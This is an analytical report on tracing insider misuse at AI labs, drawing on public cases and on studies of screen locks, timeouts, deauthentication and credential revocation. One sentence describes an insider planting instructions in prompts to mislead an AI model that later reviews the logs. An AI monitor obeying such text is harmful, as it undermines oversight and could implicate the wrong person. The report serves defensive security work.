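Lending badges has a smaller effect in this example. If people lend them often enough to raise the chance of seeing Lee's badge without Lee from 0.19 to 0.475, the door record's ratio falls from 5 to 2, and the final probability that it was Lee drops from 96 to 90 percent. Lending matters more when there is little other evidence. With only the list of holders and the door record, it reduces the probability from 42 to 22 percent.

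### Six cases and how long they took

Public cases from AI companies show which records have helped identify a person. They are a biased sample because they exclude insiders who were never noticed.

| Case | What raised suspicion | What pointed to a person | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Staff found the device | A chatbot account, queries to an internal tool, cameras | About 2 days to find it, 9 more to an arrest |
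| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | News of a conference talk | Network history under Ding's own login | 19 months after the first upload |
| Xuechen Li at xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Routine log review | Security software logs | 17 days |
| Intern at ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | Not public | Not public | Dismissal within about 2 months |
| Change to Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Users saw strange answers | Probably a change log; xAI published no name | About a day to a public explanation |
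| False accounts at Anthropic, reported in 2026 | Patterns across accounts | Request metadata | One campaign still active; others not public |

### The recorder at OpenAI

The first evidence in the OpenAI case was an object that did not identify a suspect. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

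Prosecutors first had to connect the device to a chatbot account. Between 24 and 30 September, an account associated with Alfozan's wife submitted prompts about building, hiding and encrypting an audio recorder. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that some prompts included the recorder's MAC address, a number that identifies a particular piece of network hardware. A hobbyist might ask how to build a recorder, but someone unconnected to this one would almost certainly not type its MAC address, so the likelihood ratio is very large.

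Connecting the account to Alfozan is harder. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to court documents, the wife's account referred to Alfozan's personal chatbot account, and the two shared unique identifiers and network addresses. A shared home network address is good evidence that the user was in that household rather than another in San Francisco, but it is nearly useless for deciding which spouse was typing, because both would normally use the same connection. The identifiers may not help much either if the couple shared a computer. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

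Most of the evidence that separates the two comes from inside OpenAI. About six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan allegedly used his employer's productivity agent to ask which rooms held six or more people and where meetings with external partners took place. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, summarising a Fortune report, adds that he allegedly asked about meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company HUMAIN. Together, these questions are harder to explain innocently than a search for a large meeting room alone.

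No camera covered the conference room when someone installed the recorder. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. on 28 September, the day someone compiled the device's software. This footage is weaker evidence if he normally worked nearby, because cameras would then probably have recorded him there whether or not he was guilty. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that he had no authority to use the conference room.

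OpenAI then looked for new evidence. On 5 October, a camera in the room allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second recording board of the same kind in a bag with his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. Watching what a suspect does next can settle a question that old logs don't settle, provided the suspect doesn't know about the investigation.

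Perhaps the most damaging evidence came later, at a bail hearing. A prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, and that dozens of them captured OpenAI meetings, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge still released him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence of espionage, and one of his lawyers expects most of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". The court has scheduled the trial for 20 January.

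The queries to the internal agent were in OpenAI's records for weeks before anyone found the recorder. Gioino asked the company whether the queries had triggered an alert at the time and had received no answer by publication. They look suspicious now because investigators know about the recorder, but in August they would have been a few questions about meeting rooms among a very large number of ordinary queries.

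### Copying under one's own name

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied the company's files under his own login, so the logs could have identified him from the first day. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google monitored certain transfers out of its network and combined employees' door records, network addresses and two-factor logins in one database. Ding still uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

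Google detected an upload that Ding had made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, and an investigator questioned him about it. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads only on or about 29 December, after learning, from a tip according to The Wire China, that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing. By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

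A lent badge helped to hide that Ding was in China. According to the indictment, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, another employee scanned his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December while he was away. Prosecutors told the jury that this employee was a former intern of his, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 8 December, the door log would have placed Ding in his usual building on the same day he told the investigator that he had no plans to leave Google.

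Google had an automated rule that might have exposed the badge lending. It raised an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the same employee logged in from another. An employee who lends out a badge therefore risks detection by logging in from abroad, but can reduce that risk by staying offline or disguising the connection. The indictment does not show whether the rule raised an alert about Ding. Google's investigators discovered the lending by watching footage from the building's entrance, which they did only after they suspected him.

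At the trial, Ding's lawyer admitted that Ding had copied the files but argued that they were not trade secrets. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The logs were good evidence of what he had taken but much less useful for proving whom he meant to help. He was sentenced to just under a year in prison on the remaining counts, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer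 Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

xAI says it discovered copying by Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, much faster. The company, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued him for breach of contract, trade-secret misappropriation, computer fraud and ordinary fraud in its *Complaint* (2025). According to xAI's account, reported in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li copied confidential files to his own devices on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later. A routine review of security software logs revealed the copying on 11 August. Li had accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August.

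Li allegedly tried to hide what he had done by deleting his browser history and system logs and by renaming and compressing files, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. If that is true, the records that exposed him were presumably stored somewhere he couldn't reach. xAI also says Li admitted the theft in a handwritten note, with his criminal lawyer present. With a confession, the defense can no longer suggest that someone else was using the laptop.

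According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, xAI alleges in a later complaint that Li used OpenAI's network to access the personal accounts holding xAI's source code. Online accounts often keep a history of the network addresses used to access them, and an address that belongs to a company can show where someone was working, but not whether anyone else at that company saw the files.

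Li allegedly copied a large amount in one day and then left xAI, and a departure is an obvious reason to check someone's logs. Ding spread his uploads over almost a year and stayed in his job at Google. The difference between 17 days and 19 months therefore doesn't show that xAI monitored its staff better than Google did.

### Sabotage and unauthorised changes

Sabotage may be easier to notice than copying, because something stops working. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. In a later notice to staff, the company said the interference took place in June and July and accused the intern of writing and altering code to disrupt the team's training jobs. It also sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

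ByteDance has not publicly explained how it identified the intern, so we can learn little from the case about which records help identify a person. Investigators of such a case would probably compare the times when jobs failed with the times when shared code changed, then look for the login behind each change.

xAI had two incidents in 2025 involving Grok's system prompt. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI announced the next day that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, getting around the company's review process.

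A time that exact must have come from a record, most likely a change log. The same entry would normally include an account name. xAI didn't name anyone in either incident, and outsiders can't tell whether in May it had firmly identified the person or had only an account name. Both times, the public saw the effects of the change before xAI explained it. The company promised to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.

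### One organisation behind thousands of accounts

Several people can use one account through a shared key, and one organization can also use many accounts. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. They did this for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers.

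The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not look strange for a busy customer. The evidence came from comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Once investigators know which accounts belong together, a single careless login can expose the whole group. Anthropic says that request metadata (the information sent along with a prompt) led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

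Grouping accounts also spreads mistakes. Many of the accounts belonged to resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 of them and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so an ordinary customer could easily end up in the wrong group.

Matching metadata to public profiles also produces accidental matches when the search is large. If each unrelated person's profile has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting the metadata, an investigator who checks 5,000 of them has about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one false match. The risk is much smaller if the metadata contains something unique, such as a personal email address. Anthropic hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't estimate this risk. It expressed high confidence about which company was behind each campaign but gave no separate confidence level for the individuals, and it didn't name them.

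Anthropic says little about how long the identifications took. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Watching this gave Anthropic another way to test its suspicion, much as the new camera did for OpenAI.

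### Why routine review is harder than an investigation

An investigation starts with a known incident and a short list of people. A routine review starts with everybody and usually no incident at all. Suppose that a lab has 3,000 users, three of whom are misusing a model. Its monitoring system flags 90 percent of misusers and only 1 percent of innocent users. It will flag about 2.7 misusers and 30 innocent people, so the share of flagged people who are guilty is:

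(3 × 0.9) / (3 × 0.9 + 2,997 × 0.01) = 2.7 / 32.7 ≈ 8 percent

The system flags about 33 people, and only 3 of them are guilty, even though it correctly clears 99 percent of innocent users.

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90, far stronger than the laptop evidence against Lee. In an investigation with eight suspects, one of them guilty, an alarm about Lee would raise the odds of guilt from 1:7 to 90:7, a probability of 93 percent. In the routine review, an alarm with the same likelihood ratio raises the odds from 3:2,997 to 270:2,997, a probability of about 8 percent, because many more innocent people could have set it off.

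The problem grows if the system runs repeatedly. If 1 percent of innocent users trigger an alarm each month, independently from one month to the next, about 11 percent, or roughly 340 people, will trigger at least one in a year. If 1 percent trigger an alarm each day, the lab will have about 30 false alarms a day and will soon stop reading them.

For half of the flagged people to be misusers, the lab would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09 percent without catching fewer misusers. Usually it can't do both. A stricter threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent but catch only half of the misusers. The lab would then flag three innocent people and one or two misusers.

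A second check on each flagged person is often better. If it catches 90 percent of misusers and wrongly confirms 5 percent of innocent people, the 33 names shrink to about four, of whom two or three are guilty. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. Two checks that both look for prompts about malware will make the same mistakes, because the same red-teaming work sets off both. Records of assigned work are a more useful second check, as they were for Anthropic's contractors.

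Google's interview with Ding in early December 2023 shows how this can go wrong. Ding gave a plausible explanation and put it in writing. If more than nine alarms in ten are false, an investigator who accepts a plausible explanation will nearly always be right. But searching his uploads from the previous two years would have taken little work compared with an interview, and would probably have found the 500 files three weeks earlier. Labs could run such a search automatically for everyone they flag, before anyone speaks to them.

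### How well log review performs

AI developers have published very little about how often their monitoring of staff raises false alarms or misses misuse. They may not know how often it misses misuse, since that depends on insiders they never found.

Stefan Axelsson set out the problem for computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his hypothetical example, a system produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. The example shows how low the false-alarm rate has to be when a system judges individual records.

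Researchers mostly measure detection on artificial data. In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on simulated logs from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme. The networks learned what normal activity looked like and gave unusual activity a higher score. The best network scored the insiders' activity at the 95.53rd percentile on average.

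That would greatly reduce how much an analyst has to read, but it would not come close to identifying one person. If the result carried over to a lab with 3,000 users, about 134 people would look more suspicious than the insider on a typical day. It may well not carry over, because the simulation's designers also designed its insiders, and real researchers change projects, work odd hours and run strange experiments for good reasons.

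Language models can now read the text of prompts, which older systems mostly couldn't. Anthropic's review of its contractor transcripts is one of the few public examples with numbers. The model flagged 1,197 chats, or about one in 111,000 if it read all 133 million. At that rate, a lab with a million calls a day would have about nine to check daily, which one person could manage.

Those figures don't provide an error rate, though. Anthropic's staff found no clear misuse in a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, but the true rate could still be nearly 10 percent. If the sample came from the 378 red-teaming transcripts that were flagged, up to about 36 of the flagged transcripts could have shown clear misuse. To estimate how many dangerous chats the model missed, people would have to read a random sample of the ones it didn't flag, and if dangerous chats are very rare, that sample would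 have to be huge.

The OpenAI case is even weaker evidence about AI-assisted review. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company said it used its own AI to work out where the recorder came from and identify the employee. Adam Pilton, a security adviser interviewed for Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, thinks people probably did the key work, with AI in a supporting role. Either way, we can't tell from one success how often a model would name the wrong person. An insider could also put instructions in their prompts to mislead a model that later reads the logs.

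A lab can estimate its detection rate by asking trusted staff to stage misuse without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers catch 18 of 20 staged cases, the estimate is 90 percent, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The test also covers only the methods the staff think of, and they might overlook one such as pasting documents into a notes program.

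## What screen locks, timeouts and logging out prevent

In the example of the eight colleagues with one key, a team habit of leaving screens unlocked cut the probability that Lee had sent the request from 96 to 30 percent. Locking screens would have prevented most of that drop. But neither locking screens nor logging out would have stopped someone with a copy of the key from using it.

### Four measures and the misuse each one stops

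A session lock blocks the screen until the user proves their identity again, but leaves their work open. An inactivity timeout locks or ends a session after a period without input. An overall timeout ends the session a fixed time after login, even if the user is still active. Revocation cancels a credential, such as a token or an API key, so that services no longer accept it.

| Misuse | Session lock | Inactivity timeout | Overall timeout | Revocation |
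|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague uses Lee's open laptop | Prevents it | Prevents it only once the time is up | Limits how long it can last | Ends it if somebody notices |
| A thief copies the session secret from Lee's browser | No effect | No effect while the thief stays active | Ends it | Ends it |
| Somebody copies Lee's API key | No effect | No effect | No effect | Ends it |
| A former employee's access still works | No effect | Little effect | Ends it if the lab has closed the account | Ends it |
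| Lee misuses Lee's own access | No effect | No effect | No effect | Ends it once somebody finds out |

The session secret in the second row is a long random value, usually stored in a cookie, that the browser sends with each request to identify its session. Anyone who copies it can use the session from another machine. NIST's *Session Management* describes newer methods that also require the browser to prove it holds a key stored on the device, so a copied secret doesn't work elsewhere.

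The last row matters most for a lab worried about insiders. Linwei Ding copied Google's files under his own login, so a screen lock would not have stopped him.

A screen lock gives an innocent researcher a defense if the laptop records when it locked and unlocked. In this invented log, Lee goes to lunch at noon.

```
12:02:05  laptop-2291  user=mlee  locked by user
12:20:11  gateway      user=mlee  key=mlee-1112  model=M  result=ok
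12:47:30  laptop-2291  user=mlee  unlocked with fingerprint
```

Lee's laptop was locked at 12:20, so nobody sitting at it could have typed the request. It came from a program that was already running, perhaps one Lee left on purpose, or from another machine with a copy of Lee's key. If the laptop had been unlocked, an investigator would also have to consider every colleague who was in the room.

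### The rules and their time limits

NIST's catalogue of security controls leaves organisations to set their own time limits for locks and sessions. Control AC-11 lets them lock devices automatically after a period of inactivity, require users to lock them before walking away, or do both. Tarleton State University's *AC-11*, for example, requires a lock after no more than 15 minutes. A lock is not an acceptable substitute for logging out where, for instance, people have to log out at the end of the day. AC-12 requires systems to end sessions automatically under conditions the organisation chooses, such as inactivity, a security incident or the time of day.

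NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of its guidelines for logging in to government services (Special Publication 800-63B-4, July 2025), gives numeric time limits for three levels of confidence in a user's identity. The table compares them with the rules for payment cards and US health records.

| Rule | Inactivity limit | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, AC-11 and AC-12 | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |
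| NIST SP 800-63B-4, level 1 | Optional | 30 days, recommended |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4, level 2 | 1 hour, recommended | 24 hours, recommended |
| NIST SP 800-63B-4, level 3 | 15 minutes, recommended | 12 hours, required |
| Payment cards, PCI DSS 8.2.8 | 15 minutes, required | None in this rule |
| US health records, 45 CFR 164.312 | A "predetermined time", addressable | None in this rule |

The 12-hour limit at level 3 is the only one of NIST's time limits that is a firm requirement, although every service must set some overall limit. The 2025 revision considerably loosened the level 2 limits. OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels* reproduces the earlier text, which required a new login at level 2 every 12 hours and after 30 minutes of inactivity. A lab that still cites those figures as NIST's level 2 limits is out of date.

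Overall limits on session length matter mainly when a session is stolen. If a thief copies a session secret at a random moment, the session has on average half its maximum life left, which is 6 hours at level 3 but 15 days at level 1. Level 3 also requires a key that can't leave its device, together with a PIN, password or fingerprint. A lab whose staff log in with hardware keys already meets most of these requirements, so an overall limit of 12 hours and an inactivity limit of 15 minutes would be reasonable starting points for access to weights and helpful-only models.

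The payment-card rule applies to organisations that handle card data. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the purpose of PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.8* explains that the rule aims to stop an unauthorised person from using an unattended computer and perhaps reaching the company's network through it. The rule is not meant to interrupt legitimate work. An employee can lock the screen and leave a program running, and a researcher could do the same with an overnight experiment.

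The health-privacy rule is the weakest of the group. eCFR's *Technical safeguards* lists automatic logoff as "addressable", so a hospital can use an alternative or go without if it documents why logoff would not be reasonable. A unique identity for each user is compulsory. These priorities make sense for attribution, because a timeout on a shared account does not link actions to a particular person.

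### How long a machine stays exposed

Suppose that someone walks away from an unlocked computer for *a* minutes, and that it locks after *T* minutes without input. The time during which another person could sit down and start using it is

exposure = min(*a*, *T*)

If Lee leaves the desk three times in a day, for 3, 10 and 40 minutes, the settings compare as follows.

| Setting | 3 minutes away | 10 minutes away | 40 minutes away | Total exposed |
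|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour timeout | 3 | 10 | 40 | 53 |
| 15-minute timeout | 3 | 10 | 15 | 28 |
| 5-minute timeout | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 1-minute timeout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Lee locks by hand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The common 15-minute timeout leaves more than half of Lee's time away exposed, because it never takes effect during the two shorter absences. NIST's one-hour limit for level 2 would not take effect at all.

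Nobody remembers to lock every time, but locking some of the time still helps. If Lee locks by hand on a random 60 percent of absences and a 15-minute timeout covers the rest, the expected exposure is 0.4 × 28, or about 11 minutes. That is slightly better than a 5-minute timeout with no locking by hand. Getting people to lock a little more than half the time therefore reduces exposure as much as cutting the timeout from 15 minutes to 5.

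The formula slightly overstates one part of the risk because the timer starts at the last keystroke. If Lee read a paper for four minutes before standing up, a 15-minute timeout would leave the session open for only 11 minutes after that.

The formula understates another part, because an intruder's first keystroke resets the timer. *Assentication* (Kaczmarek, Ozturk and Tsudik, 2017) points out that an inactivity timeout assumes that whoever resumes typing is the person who stopped. A colleague who sits down 14 minutes into Lee's 40-minute lunch can carry on for the remaining 26. The formula therefore measures only the time in which misuse can begin, not how long it can last. An overall timeout would eventually end the session, but a 12-hour limit could leave it open for the rest of lunch.

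Many kinds of misuse take very little time. An insider could ask a helpful-only model one question in a minute, or copy Lee's API key in a few seconds and use it later from somewhere else. How often Lee leaves the laptop open matters more for this kind of insider than how long it stays open. With every timeout in the table, the insider still has three opportunities a day, and only locking the laptop by hand removes them.

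### How often people leave machines open

For *FADEWICH*, Conti, Lovisotto and colleagues (2016) recorded how often three students left their university office over five days. An observer noted when the students left their desks and when they went through the door. In 40 hours they left 63 times, or about four times per person per day. With an ordinary timeout, each departure would have given a colleague in the room a chance to use the empty workstation before it locked.

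This is an upper limit, because Conti and colleagues assumed that students left their computers unlocked every time they walked away. The study also covered only one small office, so it is weak evidence about other places.

It is harder to find out how often people use someone else's unattended session, because the victims may never notice and nothing unusual appears in the log. Kaczmarek and colleagues call such attacks "quite common" and cite another study, but they give no rate.

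Some of this use is accidental. *Pitfalls in Designing Zero-Effort Deauthentication* (Huhta, Shrestha and colleagues, 2015) discusses hospitals where staff share terminals and doctors routinely forget to log out. A nurse can start entering notes without realising that the session belongs to someone else. The same thing could easily happen in an AI lab that keeps one computer off the network for dangerous tests, and the log would then contain the wrong name.

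All of this evidence comes from universities and hospitals, and it may be a poor guide to an AI lab, where people carry laptops into meetings or work from home. A lab could easily measure its own habits, since a laptop can record whether the user or the timer locked it. A timed lock doesn't prove that the owner had left, because they may have been sitting there reading. But if a team's laptops are almost never locked by hand, the team probably often leaves them unlocked and unattended.

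### Locking when the user walks away

A timeout treats an idle keyboard as a sign that the user has left. Several research groups have tried to detect the departure directly, so that the machine would lock sooner without interrupting people who are reading or on the phone.

Corner and Noble (2002), in *Zero-Interaction Authentication*, gave the user a small radio token to wear. The laptop's files are encrypted, and only the token can unlock the keys to them. The system works as follows:

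1. The user enters a PIN on the token, perhaps once a day.
2. The laptop contacts the token every second to check that it is still nearby.
3. If the token fails to answer three attempts, the laptop discards its keys and encrypts any file contents it holds in memory. This takes at most about five seconds.
4. When the token comes back into range, the laptop restores everything in just over six seconds.

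Corner and Noble later protected the memory of running programs as well. Their system took just under 10 seconds to protect and restore a whole machine.

This design's weakness is that it detects the token rather than the person. Lee could leave the token on the desk or lend it to a colleague, as with a badge. Radio range is also too imprecise to help if Lee is chatting two desks away while someone else uses the laptop. Corner and Noble state that their system does not defend against a trusted user with bad intentions.

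In 2014, Mare and colleagues proposed a system called ZEBRA to address the problem of nearby users. The user wears a bracelet with motion sensors on the hand that holds the mouse. The computer sorts its input into typing, scrolling, and hand movements between mouse and keyboard, and a classifier infers the same three activities from the bracelet's data. If the two sequences stop matching for long enough, the computer ends the session.

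Huhta and colleagues found that an intruder can choose when this comparison takes place, because the computer ignores the bracelet whenever nobody touches the keyboard or mouse. Suppose Lee has moved to another desk and left a session open. The intruder watches Lee, types a few keys whenever Lee types, and stops when Lee stops. The computer doesn't check anything Lee does in between. Typing is enough to do most things on a modern computer. An intruder who can only hear Lee's keyboard can try the same trick.

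According to Conti and colleagues, 40 percent of the attackers in this experiment stayed in the session for more than 10 minutes. The attackers were members of the research team who had practised, so an ordinary colleague might not stay in as long. ZEBRA still works well against people who use the wrong session by mistake, one of the problems it was designed to solve.

Other systems try to recognise the user continuously. *Preventing Lunchtime Attacks* (Eberz, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2015) measured 21 features of how people move their eyes. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who review this work, report an equal error rate of 3.98 percent among 30 people, which is the rate when the system is set to reject the right person as often as it accepts the wrong one. The eye-tracking cameras cost $2,000 to $5,000 each in 2017.

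Kaczmarek and colleagues built a cheaper device, an office chair with 16 pressure sensors that identifies people by how they sit. They tested it on 30 people, mostly graduate students, in ten-minute sessions at their own desks. The chair identified the right person 91 percent of the time within a session but only 22 percent of the time across sessions on different days, so a chair that learned Lee's posture on Monday would usually lock Lee out on Tuesday. This makes the current design unusable for continuous checks, though they treat it as a reason for a longer study. A chair that only detected whether anybody was sitting in it would avoid the problem, but it couldn't distinguish Lee from a colleague who quickly took Lee's place.

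Average error rates can also make these systems look safer than they are. *Evaluating Behavioral Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, an analysis of 16 sets of biometric data, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If a system wrongly accepts an intruder in 4 percent of checks at random, the intruder has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of passing three in a row. If the errors instead all come from the 4 percent of people whose eyes move like Lee's, those people can use Lee's session indefinitely. The analysis found systematic errors in many systems, especially those that track eye movements.

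Two simpler systems detect only that somebody has left. Conti and colleagues put nine wireless sensors around the students' office and measured how a moving body disturbed the signals between them. *De-authentication using Ambient Light Sensor* (Gangwal, Paliwal and Conti, 2023) describes a system called DEAL, which uses the light sensor already built into many computers.

| System | What it senses | Time to lock | Accuracy | Recognises a different person? |
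|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner and Noble's token | A worn radio token | About 5 seconds after losing contact | Depends on radio range | No |
| ZEBRA | Wrist movements | 11 or 50 seconds, as Kaczmarek and colleagues give both | 85% | Yes, but a practised attacker can fool it |
| Eye movements | Gaze, through a special camera | 40 seconds for 92.2% of attacks | 3.98% equal error rate | Yes |
| Posture chair | Pressure on the seat and back | 10 seconds | 91% within a session, 22% across sessions | Yes, within a session |
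| FADEWICH | Wireless signals in the room | 4 seconds for 90% of departures, 6 for all | 7 false detections of movement in 40 hours | No |
| DEAL | Light reaching the computer | 4 seconds for 89.15% of departures | 7.35% false alarms | No |

A system that always locked within six seconds would cut Lee's exposure from 28 minutes a day to 18 seconds. The DEAL detector misses about one departure in nine. If it misses long and short absences equally often, combining it with an ordinary 15-minute timeout would still cut the expected exposure to about 3 minutes a day.

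These results come from prototypes that their own designers tested, mostly on a few dozen people or fewer. The wireless system was trained and tested in only one office, and nobody's movements overlapped during the test. In a busy room with 30 desks, it would have to identify which of several people had just stood up. For most labs, a keyboard shortcut and a short timeout are still the practical choice, perhaps with a token for rooms where people handle model weights.

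### What keeps working after logout

Suppose Lee logs out of the lab's login service at six on Friday evening. Lee's browser may still have an open session with the code store, because the two services manage their sessions separately. A script can keep using Lee's API key until the key expires. On the cluster, a training job continues through the weekend. Under AC-12, ending a session stops the programs that belong to it, except those the user deliberately set to continue.

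NIST warns that an access token, and the refresh token that a program uses to get new ones, may stay valid long after the session has ended and the user has left. It tells services not to treat a token as a sign that the user is present. Investigators should be equally careful, because a token that is valid at midnight is poor evidence that Lee was present then.

A timeout can even be useless if the login service keeps a separate session. Suppose the lab's model gateway ends idle sessions after 15 minutes, but the login service's session lasts 12 hours. A colleague at Lee's unlocked laptop finds that the gateway has logged Lee out and clicks the login button. Lee's session with the login service is still open, so the colleague gets into Lee's account within a second or two, without a password or hardware key. To prevent this, the gateway has to check when Lee last proved their identity, which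 the login service can report, and require proof again if that was too long ago.

Of the four measures, only revocation stops a copied key from working. How quickly it does so depends on how services check credentials. Some services look up each token in a central record, so a revoked token fails at the next request. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time. This is quicker and works even when the central record is unavailable, but these services accept a revoked token until it expires.

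As a compromise, many labs use access tokens that last about an hour. If a program obtains one at 10:00 and the lab cancels its refresh token at 10:10, the program can keep using the access token until 11:00. Those 50 minutes are probably acceptable for ordinary work. But a thief with access to weights could copy a great deal in that time, so checking each token centrally is worth the delay there.

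Cancelling credentials doesn't necessarily stop a job that has already read the files it needs, so somebody has to cancel the job as well. Labs also need to avoid ending a week-long training run because its owner went home. Running the job under a service account with a named owner solves this, as long as the lab reassigns the account when the owner leaves the lab.

### Access that survives a departure

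Apple made a detailed allegation of this kind in a July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and two of its employees. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple after eight years and joined OpenAI in January 2026. According to *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026), Apple alleges that he kept at least one work laptop and did not respond to requests for an exit interview. He then allegedly found that a previously unknown bug in Apple's authentication still let him into its network, and downloaded dozens of confidential files about unreleased hardware.

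Gurman (2026) reports in *OpenAI engineer's 'LOL' moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* that, because of the bug, Liu still had access to internal file servers while he was working at OpenAI. These are one side's claims. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets, and the employees at the centre of the suit did not respond to Gurman's requests for comment.

If the allegation is true, a screen lock would not have stopped Liu, because he would have known how to unlock his own laptop. A 15-minute timeout would only have made him log in again. Apple needed to block the account and the device on its servers. Published reports don't make clear whether it tried to and failed because of the bug, but either way the case is a reason to test that revocation works.

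The payment-card standard requires organisations to revoke a dismissed or departing user's access immediately, and to remove or disable accounts after 90 days without use, according to WithPCI, a website that reproduces its text. The 90-day rule helps with forgotten accounts, but it doesn't apply to an account that a former employee keeps using.

US health regulators have proposed a more specific deadline. According to Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary, organisations would have to end a person's access to electronic health records within one hour of their employment ending. They would also have to tell certain other organisations within 24 hours that the access had changed or ended. The proposal is not yet law, and McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the expected date has slipped from May 2026 to July 2027. An AI developer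 could still write similar deadlines into its contracts with vendors, since it may not otherwise know that a contractor has left.

If access tokens last an hour and services don't look them up centrally, a lab can meet a one-hour deadline for ending access only by canceling the refresh token the moment the job ends. A lab that takes 20 minutes to process a departure would need tokens that last no more than 40 minutes.

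A lab can also check whether revocation worked by comparing each successful request with a list of former staff. Misuse is rare, so most monitoring produces many false alarms. This check largely avoids that problem because a former employee's credentials should never produce a successful request. The main innocent cause would be a scheduled job that nobody had transferred from the former employee's account, which the lab would want to know about anyway.

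Apple's complaint also alleges that Liu got into the network through the work computer of Yu-Ting Peng, a former colleague who was still employed at Apple at the time. Screen locks, timeouts and logging out would not have prevented this if Peng was willing to unlock the computer for him, and Apple could not have revoked her access without a reason to suspect her. Apple's logs would presumably have shown a valid session under Peng's name. Messages sent on company devices, which Apple cites in its complaint, are better evidence of who else was involved.

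## What locking costs and how people respond

Staff often complain that screen locks and forced logins only get in their way. Several studies have measured how long logins take and recorded how people avoid logging in. None took place at an AI lab, but two looked at people whose work is fairly close to that of AI researchers.

### Researchers and computing students

Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014), in *Authentication Diary Study*, asked 23 NIST employees to write down every time they had to prove their identity over 24 hours, and later interviewed 22 of them. Thirteen were researchers with a background or job title in computer science. NIST's computers locked after 15 minutes without input. The participants recorded 528 events, including some outside work and some at doors and gates, for an average of 23 each.

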